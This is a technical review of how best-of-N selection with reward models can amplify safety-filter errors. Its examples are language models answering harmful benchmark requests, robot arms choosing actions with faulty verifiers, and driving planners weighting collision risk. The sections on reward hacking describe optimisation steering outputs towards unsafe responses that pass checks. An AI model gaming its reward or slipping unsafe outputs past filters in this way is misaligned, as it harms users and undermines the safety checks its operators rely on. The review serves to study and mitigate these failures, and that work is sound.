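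The quantities $N\Psi_A(t)$ and $N\Psi_B(t)$ are the expected numbers of safe candidates and false passes in the pool that score above $t$. Suppose the false passes have the heavier upper tail of learned reward, in the sense that, as N grows, there is always a score above which the pool should contain almost no safe candidates but many false passes. Wachi and colleagues prove that the chance of selecting an unsafe candidate then approaches 100%.

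Selection can favor false passes simply because their scoring errors vary more than those of safe candidates. If the errors are roughly normal and the true rewards of accepted outputs have a limited range, the chance that the highest-scoring candidate is a false pass approaches 100% as the number of candidates grows, however rare false passes are. Yano and colleagues' crossover between correct and wrong answers likewise depends on which of two groups contains the highest score.

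Ranking can also reduce the unsafe rate, which falls towards zero as N grows if the safe candidates' scores have the heavier upper tail. If safe and unsafe candidates have the same score distribution, the unsafe rate among the system's answers equals the share of false passes among accepted draws, regardless of N.

These results are for a single prompt. If false passes have the heavier tail on only 5% of prompts, the overall unsafe rate will still approach at least 5% in very large pools. A bank that compared the scores of safe replies and false passes across all prompts combined could miss this, because the other prompts could mask the pattern on the vulnerable ones.

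### A simulation with three kinds of candidate

Wachi and colleagues illustrate the theory with a simulation in which each draw belongs to one of three groups. The reward model's score is the true reward plus a normally distributed error.

| Kind of candidate | Share of draws | Filter accepts it? | True reward | Standard deviation of scoring error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 39% | Yes | 0.8 | 0.2 |
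| False pass | 1% | Yes | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Correctly rejected | 60% | No | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Unsafe candidates made up 2.5% of the draws the filter accepted. When the system answered, its answer was unsafe 2.3% of the time with one candidate and 99.96% of the time with 8,192. The average true reward of its answers fell from 0.79 to 0.20. Choosing at random among the accepted candidates kept the unsafe rate near 2.5% however many were drawn, so the ranking caused the rise.

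The bounds cover the cases in between. A pool of 1,000 candidates contains about 390 safe ones and 10 false passes. On average, 0.09 safe candidates and 0.97 false passes score above 1.5, so the chance of selecting an unsafe candidate is at least 57%. Applying the upper bound at a score of 1.3 gives a chance of at most 77%.

When false passes are rarer, the effect still appears but takes more candidates. In the original simulation, the unsafe rate is about 70% with 1,000 candidates. If false passes were ten times rarer, the rate would still reach about 60% with 10,000 candidates.

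The result depends on the false passes having much noisier scores than the safe candidates. When Wachi and colleagues gave both groups' scores the same spread, the unsafe rate fell to zero by 32 candidates, because the safe candidates had higher true reward. With a standard deviation of 0.6 instead of 1.0 for the false passes, the unsafe rate at 8,192 candidates was 70%. Removing the false passes made the unsafe rate zero regardless of the number of candidates.

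The simulation confirms the mathematics, but its fivefold difference in spread is an assumption. Finding out how often false passes have the heavier tail requires experiments with real filters and reward models.

### Llama Guard with two reward models

For their main experiment, Wachi and colleagues took harmful requests from the test sets JailbreakBench, HarmBench and AdvBench, using 714 for testing and 179 for calibration. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 2024 model, generated 256 responses to each request.

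The safety filter was Llama Guard 3, Meta's 8-billion-parameter classifier. It accepted responses with an estimated probability of harm of 5% or less. About 83% of the responses to the calibration prompts passed, presumably because many were refusals. The Beaver reward model from the Safe-RLHF project then ranked the accepted responses, and a separate classifier from HarmBench labeled the selected response as safe or unsafe.

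Wachi and colleagues repeated the selection with a different reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, and kept everything else the same. The table shows how often the selected response was unsafe when the system didn't abstain.

| Reward model | 1 candidate | 256 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% |
| Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% |

With one candidate, the two reward models give the same result because they have nothing to rank. Selecting from 256 candidates raised the unsafe rate by about half with Beaver and lowered it by a quarter with Skywork. Each prompt contributes only one selection at that size, so the margins of error are roughly 2.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap between the reward models, particularly since both ranked the same responses.

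With Beaver, as the pool of candidates grew, the winning responses got higher proxy rewards but worse ratings from GPT-5 mini, which penalised both unsafe and useless responses.

One likely reason for the difference is that Safe-RLHF trains Beaver's reward model to score helpfulness and leaves harm to a separate cost model, which this experiment didn't use. Beaver's reward model could therefore give a high score to a detailed response to a harmful request. Wachi and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it suggests that a reward model designed for use with a particular safety model may be risky with a different filter.

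The amplification was also far weaker than in the simulation, where the unsafe rate rose more than fortyfold. However, the language-model test stopped at 256 candidates, so it is unclear how either curve would continue, and Skywork's good result may not hold for a pool of 10,000.

### Tracing the difference to the ranking

If every response the filter accepts is a false pass, any selection rule must return one. If the filter also accepts safe responses, the system returns a false pass only when one outscores every accepted safe response.

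Let $K_A$ and $K_B$ be the numbers of safe responses and false passes in the accepted set, and $M_A$ and $M_B$ their highest scores. When the system doesn't abstain and there are no tied scores, the unsafe rate is exactly

$$P(K_A=0,\ K_B>0)+P(K_A>0,\ K_B>0,\ M_B>M_A)$$

With 256 candidates, the two parts were as follows.

| Reward model | Only false passes accepted | False pass outscored a safe response |
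|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Skywork | 1.6% | 5.3% |

The middle column is the same for both reward models because they ranked the same filtered responses, so the difference between them comes entirely from ranking. Even a perfect reward model couldn't have avoided the 1.6%, but most of Beaver's unsafe selections came from pools that also contained an acceptable safe response.

Wachi and colleagues also note that, as the pool grew, unsafe selections increasingly came from competition between the two groups. This trend is weaker evidence than it seems. A single candidate has no competitor, so the part of the unsafe rate due to competition starts at zero under any selection rule. It would rise even with random selection as more pools contained both groups. With Skywork, it rose from zero to 5.3% while the total unsafe rate fell. The comparison with random selection is more informative,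 and Beaver's unsafe rate exceeded the random rate by a growing margin.

They repeated the Beaver test with ShieldGemma 2B, a Google safety classifier, as the filter, and set its cutoff to accept about the same share of responses as Llama Guard. The unsafe rate rose from 12.1% with one candidate to 14.8% with 256. The standard errors were 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points, so this increase is only weak confirmation. When the accepted set contained both safe and unsafe responses, an unsafe one had the highest score 35% of the time.

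These percentages exclude abstentions, which fell from 14.2% to 1.3% as the pool grew. As a share of all requests, unsafe responses rose from roughly 10% to roughly 15%. Even if the ranking causes no amplification, an operator who draws more candidates to reduce abstentions could send more unsafe responses because the system answers more requests.

### How far the experiment can be trusted

The experiment uses HarmBench's classifier to define "unsafe", so its unsafe rate is the rate at which Llama Guard accepts the selected response and HarmBench's classifier rejects it. This rate can be too low if both classifiers miss the same harm, or too high if HarmBench's classifier flags a harmless response.

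Automated judges often misclassify responses to adversarial prompts. The group of judges chosen for the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) passed 16.4% of hazardous responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. According to the benchmark's documentation, responses to adversarial prompts are harder for both automated judges and trained people to assess.

Using several judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), safety judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously but contradicted the human labels. Judges' errors made attacks on one small generator, Gemma 3 1B, appear more successful than they were.

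Selection could amplify the evaluator's errors as well as the filter's. If HarmBench's classifier tends to flag detailed responses, harmless or not, and Beaver gives detailed responses high scores, then the measured unsafe rate will rise with the number of candidates without any increase in real harm. To rule this out, people would need to label the winning responses at different pool sizes, and the paper reports no such check. The theorems and the simulation don't have this problem, because they specify which outputs are truly unsafe.

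The prompts also limit the result, because they all ask for something harmful. Most bank customers ask ordinary questions, so false passes would probably be much rarer for the bank, but we can't tell from the experiment how strongly the ranking would favour the few that did occur. The experiment also used only one generator.

The theory assumes that candidates are independent draws, so it doesn't cover tree search or systems that revise a draft based on its score. Wachi and colleagues suggest that such methods may amplify filter errors more, since they repeatedly steer the generator towards high scores. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

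Wachi and colleagues released the paper in August 2026, and no independent replication or published critique seems to have appeared yet. The closest support comes from robotics, where Khattar, Liu and colleagues found that false passes became more common among selected actions as the number of candidates grew (*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, 2026).

### Constrained pessimistic sampling

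To limit amplification, Wachi and colleagues adapt the chi-squared rule of Huang and colleagues, applying it only to candidates the filter accepts. Their version, constrained pessimistic sampling, abstains if the filter accepts nothing. Otherwise it clips the accepted candidates' scores to a fixed range of width $S$ to keep extreme scores from dominating. As in the original rule, a candidate's weight is the amount by which its score exceeds a cutoff, divided by $\beta$, or zero if its score is below the cutoff. The weights average 1, and the system releases one candidate at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

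A large $\beta$ makes the rule close to a random choice among accepted candidates. A small $\beta$ makes it more like best-of-N.

Let $\kappa$ be the share of false passes among accepted draws. Wachi and colleagues prove that, when the system doesn't abstain, the chance of an unsafe selection is at most

$$\kappa+\sqrt{\frac{S}{\beta}\,\kappa(1-\kappa)}$$

This bound doesn't depend on N, so drawing more candidates can't push the risk above it. Best-of-N has no such limit when false passes have the heavier tail.

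The bound is loose when false passes are rare. With $\kappa=0.1\%$ and $S/\beta=4$, it allows an unsafe rate of 6.4%, which is 64 times the contamination. A tighter bound follows from a step in the paper's own proof. No weight can exceed $1+S/\beta$, so the rule can't make false passes more than that many times as likely as a random choice would. The unsafe rate is therefore at most

$$\left(1+\frac{S}{\beta}\right)\kappa$$

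In this example, that is 0.5%. To guarantee an unsafe rate below 1%, the published bound would require a $\beta$ about twelve times the width of the score range. The rule could then raise a candidate's probability by at most about 8% over a random choice, which leaves almost no selection. The tighter bound allows a $\beta$ of one ninth of the range, which lets the rule make a good candidate up to ten times as likely as a random choice would.

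The same reasoning applies to Sriraman and Block's rule of choosing at random among the top-scoring candidates. If a system chooses at random from the top tenth of accepted candidates, it can make false passes at most ten times as likely.

In the simulation, with $\beta=1$ and scores clipped to a range of width 4, the unsafe rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.4% at every pool size, below both the published bound of 34% and the tighter bound of 12.5%. Smaller values of $\beta$ protected less. With 8,192 candidates, the unsafe rate was 4.2% at $\beta=0.1$ and 15.2% at $\beta=0.02$. True reward was highest with $\beta$ between 0.5 and 1, so in this case more caution didn't make the answers worse.

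In the Skywork experiment, constrained pessimistic sampling with 256 candidates selected an unsafe response 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for best-of-N. Skywork's highest scores went mostly to safe responses, so always taking the top-scoring one was an effective way to avoid false passes. Constrained pessimistic sampling sometimes selected lower-scoring responses, which were more often unsafe.

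This drawback is inherent in the method, because a rule that stays close to a random choice among accepted candidates can't change contamination much in either direction. Staying close to the random rate helped with Beaver but hurt with Skywork. An operator needs labelled examples of false passes, particularly among the highest-scoring accepted responses, to know in advance which rule is safer.

No choice of $\beta$ makes the output safe if the accepted set is contaminated. If one accepted reply in 1,000 discloses an account number, even a random choice would send about 1,000 disclosures in a million replies. Wachi and colleagues can bound this contamination using the filter's average error. If the filter has a mean squared error of $\bar\varepsilon_g^2$, a cutoff of $b$ and an acceptance rate of $q$, then

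$$\kappa\le\frac{\bar\varepsilon_g^2}{b^2q}$$

In the simulation, this gives 4.1%, compared with a true share of 2.5%. The operator of a real filter would have to estimate the error from correctly labelled outputs, and the error could differ between prompts.

### Making the filter stricter as the pool grows

An earlier paper, *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), studied contamination without reward ranking, in systems that keep generating programs until one passes a set of tests. Some wrong programs pass because the tests are incomplete. Generating more programs makes it more likely that one will pass, but doesn't make a passing program more likely to be correct. When a wrong program carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below 10.

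A cutoff that is strict enough for one candidate may be too lenient for the highest-scoring of many. Rho and Lee (2025) studied this problem in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, using a small experiment on film reviews. They trained a reward model on comparisons in which the simulated annotator could reject both answers. This option sets the zero point of the scale, so a score above zero predicts that an answer is acceptable.

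The same reward model then ranked the candidates and classified the winner as acceptable or unacceptable. As the pool grew from 1 to 32 candidates, the number of unacceptable winners it accepted rose from 104 to 210, although average quality improved. "Acceptable" here meant that a review was positive, not that it was safe, and another model supplied the true labels. But the cause is similar to that of safety hacking, because a larger pool offers more chances for a bad answer to score above the cutoff by mistake.

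Rho and Lee's remedy is to raise the cutoff with N. They first collect scores for prompts on which the generator rarely writes an acceptable answer. If $F(r)$ is the share of those scores at or below $r$, the cutoff $\tau_N$ for a pool of N satisfies

$$F(\tau_N)^N=F(0)$$

A pool of N candidates is then as likely to produce a score above the new cutoff as a single draw is to score above zero. For example, if 4% of these answers score above zero, the cutoff for 32 candidates would let through only about 0.13%. In the experiment, the cutoff rose from 0.26 for 4 candidates to 0.75 for 32.

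The system checked its best answer after drawing 16 candidates. If that answer fell short, the system drew 16 more and applied the higher cutoff. This reduced the unacceptable answers it accepted from 210 to 63, while average true reward fell only from 0.486 to 0.466.

The bank could apply the same idea to a separate safety filter. In the simplest case, where a false pass always outscores the safe candidates, the risk is approximately $Ne$ when that product is small. To draw ten times as many candidates at the same risk, the bank would therefore need a filter cutoff strict enough to make false passes ten times rarer. A stricter cutoff would also reject more good replies, which could cancel much of the benefit of the larger pool.

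A stricter cutoff works only if false passes tend to get lower safety scores than good replies. If the filter doesn't recognise account numbers written out in words, it may give a reply containing one a safety score of 0.99. A cutoff high enough to remove that reply would also remove most of the good ones.

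## Robots and vehicles that pick from sampled actions

A robot may select actions dozens of times during one task, while the bank's system selects once per customer. Any of the robot's selections can be unsafe. The generator, which roboticists call a policy, samples several short sequences of actions. A verifier predicts the result of each sequence and scores it for safety and progress. The robot carries out the first few steps of the highest-scoring sequence, then takes new camera images and selects again.

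Some physical robots already work this way. In *Mulligan* (2026), a policy samples N action sequences, a learned critic scores each over the next six steps, and the robot always executes the highest-scoring one.

Small error rates add up over a task. A robot that selects every five steps makes 40 selections in 200 steps. If each had an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, about a third of tasks would include at least one unsafe action. Real errors aren't independent, because an arm that has just moved too close to someone's hand is still close to it at the next selection.

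### Faults in the verifier's simulator

Khattar and colleagues measured the effect of verifier errors on LIBERO-Safety, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm must handle objects without touching obstacles or human hands. The policy was π0.5, which turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The verifier ran each candidate through a physics simulator for five steps and computed

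$$\hat R = 0.5\,\hat S + 0.5\,\hat T$$

The safety score $\hat S$ is 0 if the simulator predicts no violations and falls towards −1 as the number of predicted violations rises. The task score $\hat T$ measures progress, such as moving closer to an object or grasping it.

The researchers then added faults to the verifier's simulator but left the robot's actual environment unchanged. One fault added random errors of about 10 centimetres to the predicted object positions. The others made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. Each row of the table covers 60 cases with ten runs each. "Safe completion" means that the robot finished the task without a violation.

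| Verifier | Candidates (N) | Safe completion | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None needed | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Perfect | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Wrong object positions | 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Under-responsive arm | 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Over-responsive arm | 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |

With a perfect verifier, selecting from 75 candidates cut violations by more than half. With the three faulty verifiers, violations fell only to 9.1% on average, a reduction about a fifth as large. Across the benchmark as a whole, selecting with a faulty verifier was no worse than not selecting.

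Some groups of tasks got worse with more candidates. In the hardest human-safety tasks, with an over-responsive simulated arm, violations rose from 10% to 18% between 30 and 75 candidates, and safe completion fell from 82% to 70%. Khattar and colleagues chose this group after seeing the results because it shows the effect, so it can't indicate how common such reversals are. The rise is also only from five runs to nine out of 50. With 18 runs per task instead of ten, violations still rose, from 13% to 20%. A similar reversal in a group of obstacle-avoidance tasks weakened with the extra runs.

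The human-safety group doesn't fit the usual pattern of reward hacking either, since the winners' average predicted reward also fell. Obstacle avoidance with wrong object positions is a clearer case. When the number of candidates increased from 30 to 75, the winners' predicted reward rose from 0.182 to 0.202, while their reward in the accurate simulator fell from 0.023 to 0.022. Safe completions dropped from 16 to 10 out of 50.

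### Accepted and missed unsafe choices

The system can select an unsafe action in two ways. The first is an accepted unsafe choice, in which the verifier predicts the violation but the action's task score outweighs the penalty. A violation in one of the five steps subtracts 0.1 from the total score, and a new grasp adds 0.2. A movement that brushes a person's hand and grasps the cup therefore scores higher than one that does neither. This can happen even with a perfect verifier, because the problem is in the scoring formula's weights.

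In a missed unsafe choice, the verifier predicts no violation but the action causes one. This is the robot's version of a false pass.

Filtering out every candidate with a predicted violation, then ranking the rest by task score, prevents the system from choosing actions it predicts are unsafe. It doesn't prevent unsafe choices when the system fails to predict the violation. Khattar and colleagues applied this filter to saved decisions from 400 runs with wrong object positions, using the first N of the 75 candidates at each decision. The number of decisions with a missed unsafe choice rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75.

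Part of this rise may come from the system selecting an action more often. With five candidates, the filter rejected every candidate at 268 decisions, which the researchers left out of the count. With 75 candidates, it never rejected them all. The arm-response faults are cleaner evidence because, for those, the researchers counted missed unsafe choices under the ordinary weighted rule, which always selects an action. The count rose from 17 to 50 with the under-responsive arm and from 16 to 42 with the over-responsive one, while the number of decisions changed by less than 1%.

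The filter wouldn't have prevented any of the violations the verifier missed. Every candidate with no predicted violation has a safety score of 0, so if the weighted rule picks one of them, it has the highest task score in that group, and the filter picks it too. Any other rule that relies only on the verifier's predictions also treats a missed violation as safe, so catching one requires another source of information, such as a separate collision checker.

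For all three faults, runs with at least two missed unsafe choices also became more common as N grew. Two such choices may be part of one collision, since an arm can stay in contact with the same obstacle.

### Soft selection and new weights

Khattar and colleagues tried two remedies with 75 candidates. One was soft best-of-N, which picks at random but favours high scores. It reduced violations from 7.8% to 5.2% with the under-responsive arm, from 9.5% to 7.2% with the over-responsive arm, and from 9.8% to 8.2% with wrong object positions. These are the better results among four settings tried on the same cases, and no setting was best for both safety and completion under every fault.

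With the under-responsive arm, soft selection reached 53.0% safe completion, compared with 49.8% for ordinary best-of-N with a perfect verifier. The benefit of soft selection may therefore not have come from correcting the verifier's errors. The difference may be chance, or the five-step score may be a poor guide to finishing a task, so that following it less strictly helps even when the predictions are right. Testing soft selection with a perfect verifier would help separate these explanations.

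The other remedy was to refit the safety and progress weights, using saved decisions for which the accurate simulator had scored every candidate. In the human-safety group, soft selection had violations in 2 of 50 runs with the new weights, compared with 6 of 50 with the original weights.

Results elsewhere were mixed. Over the 57 cases not used for fitting, violations fell from 5.4% to 4.4% with the over-responsive arm but rose from 3.2% to 5.1% with the under-responsive one. With wrong object positions, the fitted weight on safety was zero, and violations rose from 8.5% to 9.2%. The fit maximised average reward, and the noisy safety predictions apparently improved that average too little to receive any weight. This makes maximising average reward an unacceptable way to set the weights when safety is a hard constraint.

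### A learned score that fails on near-identical plans

Khattar and colleagues used a simulator with artificial faults as their verifier. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) tested scores learned from comparisons. They gave the planner an exact simulator, so any failure not caused by the planner's own limits came from the learned score.

The planner starts from a policy trained to copy demonstrations. At each step it makes 256 noisy variations of that policy's plan, each 20 steps long, and scores them. It then averages the plans, weighted as in soft best-of-N, executes the first action of the average and starts again. Selection is strong when the temperature is very low, and the planner is then essentially best-of-256.

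In one task, a simulated arm had to open a drawer. One of the researchers compared 300 pairs of video clips without being told which was better, and a reward model learned from those choices. The choices matched the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs the person could decide, and the reward model was 97% accurate on held-out pairs. With strong selection, the arm opened the drawer in none of 20 runs, while the copied policy, used directly, opened it every time. True return, the total true reward over a run, fell by 76%, from 898 to 216.

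The likely cause is the 55 pairs that the person couldn't tell apart. When Bakshi and Bose replaced all 300 labels with the true order, the robot opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs under strong selection. When they used the true order but left out those 55 pairs, it never opened the drawer. Leaving out 55 random pairs instead didn't cause the same drop, so the close pairs mattered more than the number of labels. The planner's candidates are all slight variations of one plan, and ranking them depends on the small differences the person couldn't see.

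Held-out accuracy did not reveal this. A reward model trained on 500 synthetic comparisons was 88% accurate, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with true return among the planner's own candidates. Another reward model, for a hopping robot, performed poorly on its training data but ranked the planner's candidates well.

Bakshi and Bose also tested plain best-of-N on single actions. With a reward model trained on 500 comparisons, the best of 16 candidates did worse than one random candidate, with a return of 530 against 755 on the drawer task and 375 against 878 on a plate-sliding task. With 2,000 comparisons, selection beat a single candidate at every N, but the full planner was still unsafe on the plate task.

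### How much selection a score can justify

Bakshi and Bose derive a limit on how misleading a score can be within one pool. Let $p_i$ be the probability of selecting candidate $i$, and measure how far the rule is from a uniform random choice by

$$s=\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Np_i-1)^2}$$

The true gain over a random choice differs from the predicted gain by at most $\sigma_e s$, where $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the scoring errors within the pool.

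Random choice has $s=0$, while always taking the top candidate has $s=\sqrt{N-1}$, or about 16 for 256 candidates. If the scores are normally distributed, the top one is about 2.8 standard deviations above the average. A gain is then guaranteed only if $\sigma_e$ is less than about 0.18 of the scores' own standard deviation, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.98 between score and true return. This limit assumes the worst possible arrangement of errors, and real errors are rarely that bad. But the requirement gets stricter as $N$ grows, because $\sqrt{N-1}$ rises much faster than the top score.

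The rule with the best guarantee is a version of chi-squared pessimism, with its strength set by $\sigma_e$. To estimate $\sigma_e$, Bakshi and Bose rank 100 pairs of the planner's own candidates and count the share $c$ that the reward model orders the same way. Under a normal approximation, the correlation is $\sin(\pi(c-\tfrac12))$. This is 0.71 when $c$ is 75% and zero when $c$ is 50%, at which point the planner stops selecting by score.

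When pairs were ranked by true return, this rule succeeded in every run on the drawer and plate tasks and kept 86–94% of the copied policy's return. It therefore protects against bad selection but does not improve on that policy. On a window-opening task where selection helped, the rule lost some of the gain.

A real robot has no access to true return, so people would have to rank the pairs. When the person whose labels had trained the reward model ranked the 100 pairs, the arm opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other researcher's rankings, it succeeded in all 10. A labeller who shares the reward model's mistakes can't reveal them, although correcting for the many ties also restored success in all 10 runs.

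Collecting labels from the planner's own runs helped more than most changes to the selection rule. When half of 500 comparisons came from those runs, strong selection opened the drawer in 8 of 10 runs, up from 11 of 20. The evidence comes from small networks in simulation and two human labellers, who were also the researchers.

### Success and failure can rise together

Robot developers also train policies on learned scores. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied Robometer, a reward model that judges from video whether a robot has followed an instruction, in *CriticHack*. They used its scores to train a policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The policy's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the rate at which it opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete raised success by 13.9 points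 and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error.

A developer watching the success rate would have missed the problem, and Robometer's overall accuracy also looked good. Robometer scored successful runs above failed ones 85% of the time, but above runs that opened the wrong drawer only 54% of the time. Most failures involve little movement and get low scores, so the overall figure mostly reflects them.

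The same imbalance explains why wrong-drawer failures became more common. Before training, successes averaged a score of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all runs together 0.32. Under mild optimisation, an outcome becomes more common if its average score exceeds that of competing outcomes. Wrong-drawer failures therefore replaced some of the low-scoring failures, even though they scored slightly below successes. The rule follows from the exponential weighting that soft best-of-N approaches in large pools, so a selector using the same score should show the same tendency. Under stronger optimisation, the very highest scores matter most. When Luo and colleagues trained a selector to choose among 24 fixed noise inputs to the policy, it sometimes settled on those with the highest scores, and the success rate then fell as wrong-drawer failures replaced successes.

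The effect also appeared on a physical arm, which opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of 120 trials after training on Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training on true completion.

The averages also provide a test that needs only a few hundred runs of the untrained policy, labelled by outcome. It predicted correctly in all nine of the researchers' main studies, and they made seven of those predictions before training. The fix they propose works only in simulation. Before computing the score, they return every object that the instruction doesn't mention to its original place and render the images again, so moving the wrong object earns nothing.

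### Collision terms in driving scores

Many experimental driving systems choose among trajectories, which are planned paths for the next few seconds. An influential example is the winner of a 2024 competition on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hydra-MDP*, grouped 700,000 recorded trajectories into up to 8,192 typical ones. For each new scene, a network predicts how every one of them would score on the benchmark's separate measures, and the car takes the trajectory with the lowest cost:

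$$-\big(w_1\log \hat s_{\text{human}}+w_2\log \hat s_{\text{NC}}+w_3\log \hat s_{\text{DAC}}+w_4\log(5\hat s_{\text{TTC}}+2\hat s_{\text{C}}+5\hat s_{\text{EP}})\big)$$

Here $\hat s_{\text{human}}$ is similarity to human driving, NC is the absence of collisions and DAC means staying on the drivable area. The last term combines time to collision, comfort and progress.

The collision term lowers a trajectory's score but doesn't rule the trajectory out. Li, Wang and colleagues found the best weights by search, typically between 0.1 and 1 for $w_2$ and between 1 and 10 for $w_4$. If $w_2=0.1$ and $w_4=1$, a trajectory with a predicted 50% chance of collision scores only 0.07 lower than a safe one, and a 7% higher value inside the last logarithm offsets the difference. If both weights were 1, that value would have to double.

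In tests, increasing the set from 4,096 to 8,192 trajectories improved the overall score from 82.6 to 83.0 and the collision measure from 97.7 to 97.9. The scorer had trained on simulated results for every trajectory in the set, which probably helped.

Successors such as Hydra-MDP++, GTRS and DriveSuprim also rank large sets of trajectories. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead ranks the 8 or 20 trajectories that an existing planner proposes for the scene. Its scorer predicts nine measures and combines them with NAVSIM's formula, which multiplies the collision measure and three other rule measures by a weighted average of progress, comfort and similar qualities.

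In the benchmark, an at-fault collision with another road user sets the whole score to zero. When the same multiplication uses predicted probabilities, a collision risk only lowers the score. Suppose one trajectory has a 90% predicted chance of avoiding a collision and a quality of 0.95, and another has 99% and 0.85. The products are 0.855 and 0.842, so the car takes the first trajectory, which has ten times the predicted collision risk. If the car crashed, this would be an accepted unsafe choice in Khattar and colleagues' terms.

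Li, Zhang and colleagues improved the scorer by training it on human trajectories altered to just avoid or just cause a violation, since planners rarely propose such close calls. Over 12,146 test scenes with one planner, the share of selected trajectories that broke at least one of the multiplied rules, such as those on collisions and road boundaries, fell from 3.70% to 3.35%. That planner averaged 98.27 out of 100 on the collision measure, and always picking the best available trajectory on this measure would have given 99.26. More than half of the shortfall from 100 therefore came from selection rather than from a lack of collision-free candidates.

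The overall score can also improve while collisions increase. On NAVSIM's first version, adding the improved scorer to this planner raised the overall score from 89.0 to 89.9, but the collision measure, where higher is safer, fell from 98.6 to 98.3. On the second version, the collision measure stayed at 98.3, so the decline may come from differences between the evaluations.

The benchmark's collision measure is also more lenient than a hard safety constraint. It counts only collisions for which the car is responsible and gives a smaller penalty for hitting a static object (*MORE*, 2026). The second version also cancels a penalty if the human driver committed the same violation (*CLOVER*, 2026).

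### Verifiers that rarely predict a crash

Some driving verifiers are world models that generate video of what the car's camera would show if the car followed a given trajectory. A separate formula then scores the video. If the video shows no collision, the formula applies no collision penalty, however heavily it weights safety.

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested two world models, Vista and GEM, on 100 recordings of real accidents. Starting half a second before impact, Vista generated a collision in 9% of cases and GEM in 12%. In the other videos, the oncoming vehicle sometimes vanished, or the camera car slowed down, contrary to its specified trajectory. Most driving datasets contain almost no crashes, so nearly all the dangerous situations a model is trained on end safely.

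The researchers trained a new model on accident videos as well as ordinary driving. It generated the collision in 86% of cases. It also generated a false collision in 8% of uneventful clips from the same collection, compared with 2% for the older models. The accident test somewhat favours the new model because its training videos came from the same collection as the test scenes.

Another test of selection used recordings from a research van approaching a pedestrian dummy. A human drove the van, and each world model had to choose between continuing and braking. In the 30 decisions made after the dummy began to cross, Vista's predictions led to braking 30% of the time, while the new model's predictions always led to braking. Both models used the same scoring formula, so most of Vista's choices were unsafe choices that went undetected, and changing the safety weight could not reliably have corrected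 them. The new model's only errors were three decisions to brake just before the dummy started to cross.

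## Independent checks and what can be guaranteed

If a world model's predicted video omits a collision, the car gets no signal to brake. Checks that don't rely on a learned score, such as compilers, tests, collision checks and proof checkers, can catch some of these misses. They apply fixed rules, so a candidate can't pass merely by resembling answers that people like. But each check covers only the condition it was written to test.

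| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | The program is well-formed | Whether it does the right thing |
| Tests | The program gave the expected results on the inputs tried | All other inputs |
| Collision check | The planned path stays clear of the mapped objects | Missing or misplaced objects, and errors in carrying out the plan |
| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the statement matches what people meant |
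| Search for an account number | The number doesn't appear in any of the listed forms | Every other way of conveying it |

*Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, notes that tests are less thorough than proof checkers and can pass wrong programs or fail correct ones. In an example from Stroebl and colleagues, a model had to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. Its function also rounded them down to whole numbers, but passed because the standard tests contained only whole numbers.

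A proof checker has no such gap, since any proof it accepts is correct. It may reject some correct proofs, but the system can compensate by sampling more candidates. The weak point is the formal statement. If it only requires a sorting program to produce output in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

Language models now write some of these formal statements, which adds another source of error. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) describes a system that translates instructions into temporal logic, a formal language for conditions over time. The system scores each translation on whether it keeps the original meaning and abstains if the evidence is too weak. Its limit on translation errors is statistical, so a plan that provably satisfies the translated rule could still violate the original instruction.

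The bank could convert number words in each reply to digits, delete everything that isn't a digit and search the result for the customer's account number. This would catch an account number written out in words and most that are split across two sentences, but not one written backwards. Keeping the account number out of the generator's input would be safer.

A second check helps only if it fails for different reasons from the first. In Khattar and colleagues' robot experiments, a collision checker that used the same wrong object positions as the verifier would have missed many of the same collisions.

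### More attempts at an incomplete test

Suppose a system generates programs until one passes its tests. Let $r$ be the chance that a single program is correct and $s$ the chance that the tests reject a wrong one. If the tests accept every correct program, the chance that a passing program is correct is

$$\frac{r}{r+(1-r)(1-s)}$$

This formula doesn't include the number of attempts. But across many tasks, the accepted programs get worse as the system makes more attempts, because easy tasks pass early and later attempts go to hard ones.

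Stroebl and colleagues estimated the values for Llama 3.1 8B on a set of programming problems. About 58% of the tasks were easy, with $r = 0.87$, and the rest were hard, with $r = 0.13$. The tests rejected 75% of wrong programs. These values give the following results.

| Attempts allowed | Correct program | Wrong program | No program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% | 33% |
| 2 | 64% | 17% | 18% |
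| 5 | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Unlimited | 72% | 28% | 0% |

A stronger model that gets more than 72% right on its first attempt would beat this one, no matter how many attempts the weaker model had. If the penalty for a wrong program equals the reward for a correct one, two attempts are best. If the penalty is ten times the reward, making no attempt is best. In the paper's experiments with four models, the best number of attempts was at most five when the penalty was four times the reward.

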